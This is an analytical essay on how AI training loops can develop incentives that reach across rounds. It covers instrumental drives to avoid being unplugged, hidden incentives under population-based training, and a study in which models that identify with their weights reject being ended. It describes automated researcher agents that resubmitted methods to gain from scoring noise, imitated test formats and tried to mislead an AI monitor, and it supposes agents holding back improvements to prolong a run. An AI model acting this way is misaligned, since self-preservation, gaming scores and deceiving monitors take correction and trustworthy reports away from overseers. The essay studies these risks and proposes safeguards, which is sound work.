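In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), Omohundro argued that AI systems with harmless goals can still behave harmfully. He described several "drives", tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". His later essay *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) uses the example of a robot that wants only to win chess games. An unplugged robot wins no games, so the robot has a reason to stop people from unplugging it. It also has reasons to acquire money and computing power, copy itself, and resist anyone who wants it to play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess.

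*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) states the condition behind this argument, which is that the agent's final goal extends some way into the future. Such an agent can usually do more for its goal if it continues to exist. Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. People fill in tax returns to avoid trouble, without any drive to do so, and an agent could likewise protect itself only as a means to its goal.

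He added that software can copy itself and move between machines, so keeping its goal may matter more to it than keeping any particular body. The loop that saves up failures could therefore let the staff replace its attacker every round, but it would have more reason to resist a new goal, such as fixing the most dangerous failures first.

The argument applies only to a system that acts on such a goal. For a training loop to do so, it needs four things:

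- **A goal that spans rounds.** Something in the loop must represent a result beyond the current round and choose actions for its sake.
- **Memory between rounds.** The loop must be able to continue what it started. The memory need not be a file, since unfixed failures stay in the defender, where the next round can find them.
- **A model of the loop.** It must predict how its actions now will affect later tests, training or decisions by the staff.
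- **Authority over the next round.** It must be able to change what happens next, by choosing the tasks, for example, or by deciding which failures to fix.

GPT-Red's self-play loop has memory and perhaps a model of how it works, but it has no goal that spans rounds and no authority over the next round.

### Changing the future without planning

A loop can also come to influence its own future without meeting these conditions. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies learners that change the data they later receive. A news recommender, for instance, can become more accurate by predicting its readers better or by driving away the readers who are hard to predict. An incentive to change the data is "hidden" if the learner would not learn to follow it, even though doing so would improve its score.

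Their main test was a game in which a learner plays against its own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the current reward by 0.5 and raises the next one by 1. A learner that always cooperates averages 0, while one that always defects averages −0.5. The researchers set the learner to maximise only its current reward, so it should defect. Cooperating counted as failing the test because it meant the learner was giving up current reward for a future benefit it was supposed to ignore.

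In a simpler test, the learner had to predict two random numbers, each with an average of zero. The best prediction for each was zero, but predicting more than 0.5 for one of them made the other easier to predict next time.

Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop called population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel and, at regular intervals, overwrites the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. It also randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. Ordinary learners almost always passed both tests, but large populations with the outer loop often failed them, even though the reward was the same throughout and no learner looked ahead. Failures were more common with larger populations and shorter intervals.

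One explanation is that the outer loop selects over longer periods than the learning inside it. A learner that has cooperated for several steps tends to score better at the end of the interval, so the outer loop copies it. This can't be the whole explanation, because learners also failed when the interval was a single step.

Krueger and colleagues suggest that the outer loop also picks up a correlation between past and present cooperation. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated last time too, so it is getting the benefit. In their example, one of five cooperators starts to defect, scores 0.5 and is copied over a neighbour. At the next step the original defector scores −0.5, the worst result of the five, so the copy replaces it rather than another cooperator.

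Further experiments separated the two explanations. A different outer loop, which added up rewards over the whole interval, produced cooperation only when the interval was longer than one step. Q-learning, a standard method, settled into mostly cooperating in 10 of 30 runs with no outer loop. This happened only from a particular starting point, but it showed that correlation could be enough to produce cooperation.

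#### The simulated news service

The researchers also simulated a news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. Recommending an article to one type of user increased that type's interest in similar articles, and users who liked the top recommendation became more likely to return. The audience would change no matter what the recommender did, so the experiment tested whether the outer loop increased that change.

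The outer loop copied recommenders within a group of 20 every ten steps, choosing which to copy by their accuracy. Accuracy rose faster than without the loop. The mix of users and their interests also changed faster, and interests changed more overall. Faster learning alone might explain these differences, so the researchers compared recommenders at the same level of accuracy. Those with the outer loop had changed their audience more when accuracy was above 60%, but less when it was below.

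To fix this, the researchers tried context swapping, which rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment. If a learner cooperates, the benefit goes to the next learner, a competitor. In the two tests, this reduced failures to nearly the ordinary level, although groups of ten learners with one-step intervals still cooperated up to 20% of the time. In the news simulation, it made no significant difference to how the audience changed. The copies had become different from each other, so a recommender suited to one audience could be wrong for the next.

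#### The same effect in a red-team-and-retrain loop

The training update in GPT-Red's loop fails the delayed-gain test from one round to the next, but adding an outer loop could change that. A developer might run 20 self-play loops side by side and, every ten rounds, replace the worst with copies of the best. Each defender would be scored on how well it resists its own attacker. If a defender kept falling for one harmless trick, its attacker might keep being rewarded for that trick and learn few dangerous ones. The defender would lose a little in every round, but by the tenth it would face a weaker attacker and could score better than the other defenders. Selection would then favour defenders that keep their attackers weak, even though nothing in the loop had planned this.

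The seven steps of GPT-Red's training do not include such an outer loop, but a developer would add one by starting several runs and continuing only the most promising.

### What researchers have found since

Later work gives some reassurance about loops that change their own data. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, considers a video platform that predicts how long people will watch each video. The platform promotes videos with high predictions, so people watch them for longer, and the next model trains on the result. In its simplest form, retraining follows the rule

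next prediction = (α × quality + β × current prediction) ÷ (1 + δ)

Here α is the influence of the video's real quality, β is the influence of the model's own prediction, and δ is a penalty on large predictions. If a video has a quality of 1, with α = 1 and β = 2, then without a penalty its predictions start at 0, go to 1, 3, 7 and 15, and keep growing. With δ = 4 they go to 0.2, 0.28 and 0.312, and settle at one-third. That is lower than the video's real quality, but every video's prediction shrinks in the same proportion, so the platform still ranks the videos correctly.

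Hardt proves that a suitable penalty makes retraining converge in this way however strong the feedback is, as long as something outside the model has some influence on the outcome. In a red-team-and-retrain loop, attacks by people outside the company could be that outside influence. The result applies to models that predict and does not cover systems that choose actions to change their data.

*MONA* (2025) tries to keep a system from learning long schemes. It rewards each action for its immediate result plus an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The system can still take steps that help later, as long as the overseer sees their value, but it gains nothing from a scheme that the overseer doesn't understand. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) notes as a weakness that the method comes closer to ordinary reinforcement learning the more the overseer's approval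 depends on results. Krueger and colleagues' experiments suggest that a developer could also favour such schemes again by keeping whichever systems did best in the long run.

Agents that improve themselves can also become less safe without any plan. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) reports this for agents that retrain themselves, store memories, create tools or reorganise their own workflows. Retraining could make a model less safe even when its self-generated training data contained nothing openly harmful.

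#### What a model counts as itself

Whether a model has reasons to continue may depend on what it takes itself to be. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained versions of five open models to use "I" for different things, including the model's weights, its running process and its whole model family. The training texts described only what the model was and when it would end, without expressing wishes, intentions or value judgements.

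The researchers then described a maintainer who proposed to end one of these things, and asked the model whether it approved. Models that identified with their weights became 45 percentage points more likely to reject a proposal to end the weights, and models that identified with their family became 27 points more likely to reject a proposal to end the family. Models that identified with their family also became 17 to 35 points less likely to reject the other changes, such as replacing their weights or their goal. A defender like this might accept retraining in every round and object only when someone wanted to end the series. Hao and Ho also found that models given control over a successor tended to build it as their own continuation.

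These choices show that a model can acquire a preference that spans rounds from training that never mentions such a preference. They were choices in short written scenarios, so they don't show that a model would resist in a real training loop.

### Anthropic's automated researchers

In August 2026, Anthropic published a paper describing a loop that meets more of the four conditions than GPT-Red's does. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents propose, carry out and check methods for making other models safer. The work covered ten kinds of failure, including prompt injection and deception.

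For each kind, four "librarian" agents first surveyed earlier research. Five researcher agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel, repeating these steps:

1. An agent reads the survey, the rules and everyone's earlier results, then chooses a training method.
2. It writes a short paper on the method before seeing any results.
3. A monitor, also an AI model, checks the code against the rules. For example, the agent may not train on the test questions or copy answers from a stronger model.
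4. The method trains a small model for about 30 minutes.
5. A separate evaluator scores the trained model, and the result goes onto a shared forum and leaderboard.

Each round is a new session, but the agent keeps a file of what it has tried and how it scored. The run ends after 48 hours or when the results stop improving.

The score is the geometric mean, across tests, of the share of the gap to a perfect result that the method closes, so the agents can't do well by neglecting one test. A method that closes 80% of the gap on two tests and 10% on a third scores 40%, while an ordinary average would give it 57%.

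The best methods scored from 26% on sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) to 96% on reward hacking, with 79% on prompt injection. They beat the untrained model on a held-out test for all ten failures. Experienced human researchers had submitted ideas for seven of the failures, and on those the agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. This comparison favours the agents, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' best score was picked from roughly 150 noisy ones.

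All ten of the best methods also made the small models worse at following detailed instructions. For five of the failures, including prompt injection, the drop was 9.5 to 12 points. These methods still passed the check on general ability because it could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points.

In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. It closed 65% of the safety gap in about 60 hours, using about 2,400 training examples. Anthropic's full training, which produced the released model, closed 72%.

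#### Cheating across rounds

Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score from noise in the scoring. One agent described this as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". If the noise had a standard deviation of 3 points, the best of ten submissions would on average score 4.6 points above the method's true level. In ten attempts, an agent imitated the format of a test, and in eight, an agent tried to mislead the monitor. Some attempts fell into more than one group. None of the 39 produced a method that the researchers reported as the best.

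The resubmissions show that some agents understood how the loop scored them and took advantage of its repetition, but not that any agent accepted a worse result in one round to gain in a later one.

| Condition | GPT-Red's self-play loop | Automated researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Goal that spans rounds | No; each goal lasts for one attempt | Yes, for up to 48 hours |
| Memory between rounds | Yes, in the weights | Yes, in files, the forum and the leaderboard |
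| Model of the loop | Possible | Yes, at least in some agents |
| Authority over the next round | None | Partial; agents choose the next method, but not the tests, the rules or the maximum length |

The automated researchers probably plan across rounds within one run. A tester could check by telling some agents that one round remains and others that twenty do. If only the second group spent a round on an experiment that was bound to score badly but would teach them something, that group would pass the delayed-gain test across rounds. Such planning is useful, and researchers do it all the time.

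The rule for ending a run is more worrying. A run can end early if results stop improving, so an agent that wanted to continue could release its improvements slowly, like the loop that fixed ten failures at a time. None of the three kinds of cheating involved this, but a monitor looking for broken rules might not notice an agent holding back improvements.

### When AI systems design their successors

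The automated researchers improve other models. If AI systems designed their own successors, selection could act on how well they did so. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, adapts the equations of biological evolution to this case. The basic rule is the same for both:

amount of a design in the next generation = sum over all parents of (amount of the parent × its fitness × the chance that it produces this design)

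Mutations in DNA are small, random and roughly reversible, so a population can move back and forth among a limited set of designs until it settles into a stable mixture. But an AI system could design a successor that has almost nothing in common with it. Harris therefore arranges the possible programs in an endless branching tree, in which each program leads only to new ones. People control fitness, because they decide how much computing power each program's descendants receive, but not what a program designs.

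In such a tree, a program's long-term success depends more on its descendants than on its own fitness. The lineage exponent measures this success as the average factor by which a program's line of descent grows per generation in the long run. Suppose one program has a fitness of 3 but its successors all have a fitness of 1, while another program and all its successors have a fitness of 2. If both lines start in equal amounts, the first leads by 3 to 2 after one generation. After ten generations, the second leads by 1,024 to 3 and makes up 99.7% of the total.

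Selection can thus favour programs that are good at designing successors over programs that perform best now. A planner that cared about its lineage would aim for the same result, but selection can produce it without any program looking ahead.

In this theory, fitness need not rise steadily, and it could fall towards zero if each program designed a slightly worse one. Harris proves that average fitness approaches the best reachable level if that level is finite and every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy, which only copies itself. The locked copies preserve the fitness the lineage has already reached.

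High fitness does not guarantee good behaviour. Suppose real ability can contribute at most 8 units of fitness and deceiving the evaluators at most 2. Under the same conditions, the population approaches the maximum of 10, which requires as much of both as possible. This assumes that the two contributions to fitness add together and that ability and deception develop independently, so deception never interferes with the work.

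Harris suggests allocating computing power by automatic tests instead of human judgement, which would remove the reward for deceiving people but not for exploiting flaws in the tests. The automated researchers' behaviour supports that reservation. Benchmarks scored them and an AI monitor approved their code, but a few tried to mislead the monitor.

The theory otherwise fits today's loops poorly. The programs it describes do not communicate, respond to what people do, or combine earlier designs, whereas the automated researchers read one another's results and extend one another's code.

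### Development as a set of bounded tasks

Drexler would reply to these worries that none of this work needs an agent that tries to protect its own future. Surveying research, proposing a method, checking code and scoring a model are separate tasks, and each ends when it produces its result. Anthropic's loop already works roughly this way, using different components for each task and starting a new session every round. Drexler also argued in 2026 that developers keep components because they are useful and do not score them on whether they survive.

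The reply is convincing as long as the tasks stay separate. They would stop being separate if an agent could leave itself private notes about its later plans, or if one component both proposed changes and chose the tests for them. Rewarding a component for the results of a whole series of rounds would also give it an incentive to influence rounds other than its own.

In Krueger and colleagues' experiments, the outer loop favoured learners that gave up reward now for reward later, even though the learners had no persistent identity and optimized only the current reward. The arrangement can therefore fail even when every task is short, if developers choose which components to keep by their long-run results.

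### A safeguard for each condition

| Condition | Safeguard | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Goal that spans rounds | A fixed budget, which results cannot extend | The loop may stop while it is still improving, or run on with little to do |
| Memory between rounds | No private memory; agents keep only records that people can read | Agents repeat work, or people spend time reading |
| Model of the loop | Scoring set outside the loop, so that understanding it gives no way to change it | People must build new tests as old ones become outdated |
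| Authority over the next round | A person approves every change to the objective | Delay, and demands on a few people's attention |

A fixed budget removes the advantage of saving up failures. If the staff had given the loop in the first example ten rounds, whatever its results, fixing everything at once would have brought it 60 + 9 × 4 = 96 failures. Fixing ten at a time would have brought it the same total but left users exposed. But the right budget is hard to know in advance. The automated researchers needed 14.5 hours to overtake the best human idea on jailbreaks, so a 12-hour limit would have stopped them too early.

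How much restricting memory hurts performance depends on what memory remains. When Chen and colleagues removed the shared forum from a run on sycophancy, the best score dropped from 23.3% to 17.1%, although each figure comes from a single run. Banning private files but keeping the forum should lower the score less, because agents could still learn from one another there. But information can also remain in a model's weights, reused code or training examples, where a person reading the records may miss it.

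Setting the scores outside the loop prevents an agent from making its own test easier. The agent can still exploit a test that is already flawed, and people still have to find what the test misses, as with the small models that became worse at following instructions.

Human approval is practical only for a few decisions. Reviewing each of the 1,601 methods for half an hour would take about 800 hours. Approving one objective for each of the ten failures would take five hours at the same rate, but the person would see none of the methods. Approval also works only if the person foresees what an objective will encourage. Someone could easily approve "Fix as many failures as possible" without realising that it rewards delay.

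An outer loop like the one Krueger and colleagues used needs a different remedy, because it can favour behaviour that shapes later rounds even when none of the four conditions holds. A developer who compares several self-play loops could test all the defenders on the same attacks, instead of judging each by its own attacker. A defender would then gain nothing by keeping its attacker weak. The developer would have to keep renewing the shared attacks, as with any test used for selection.
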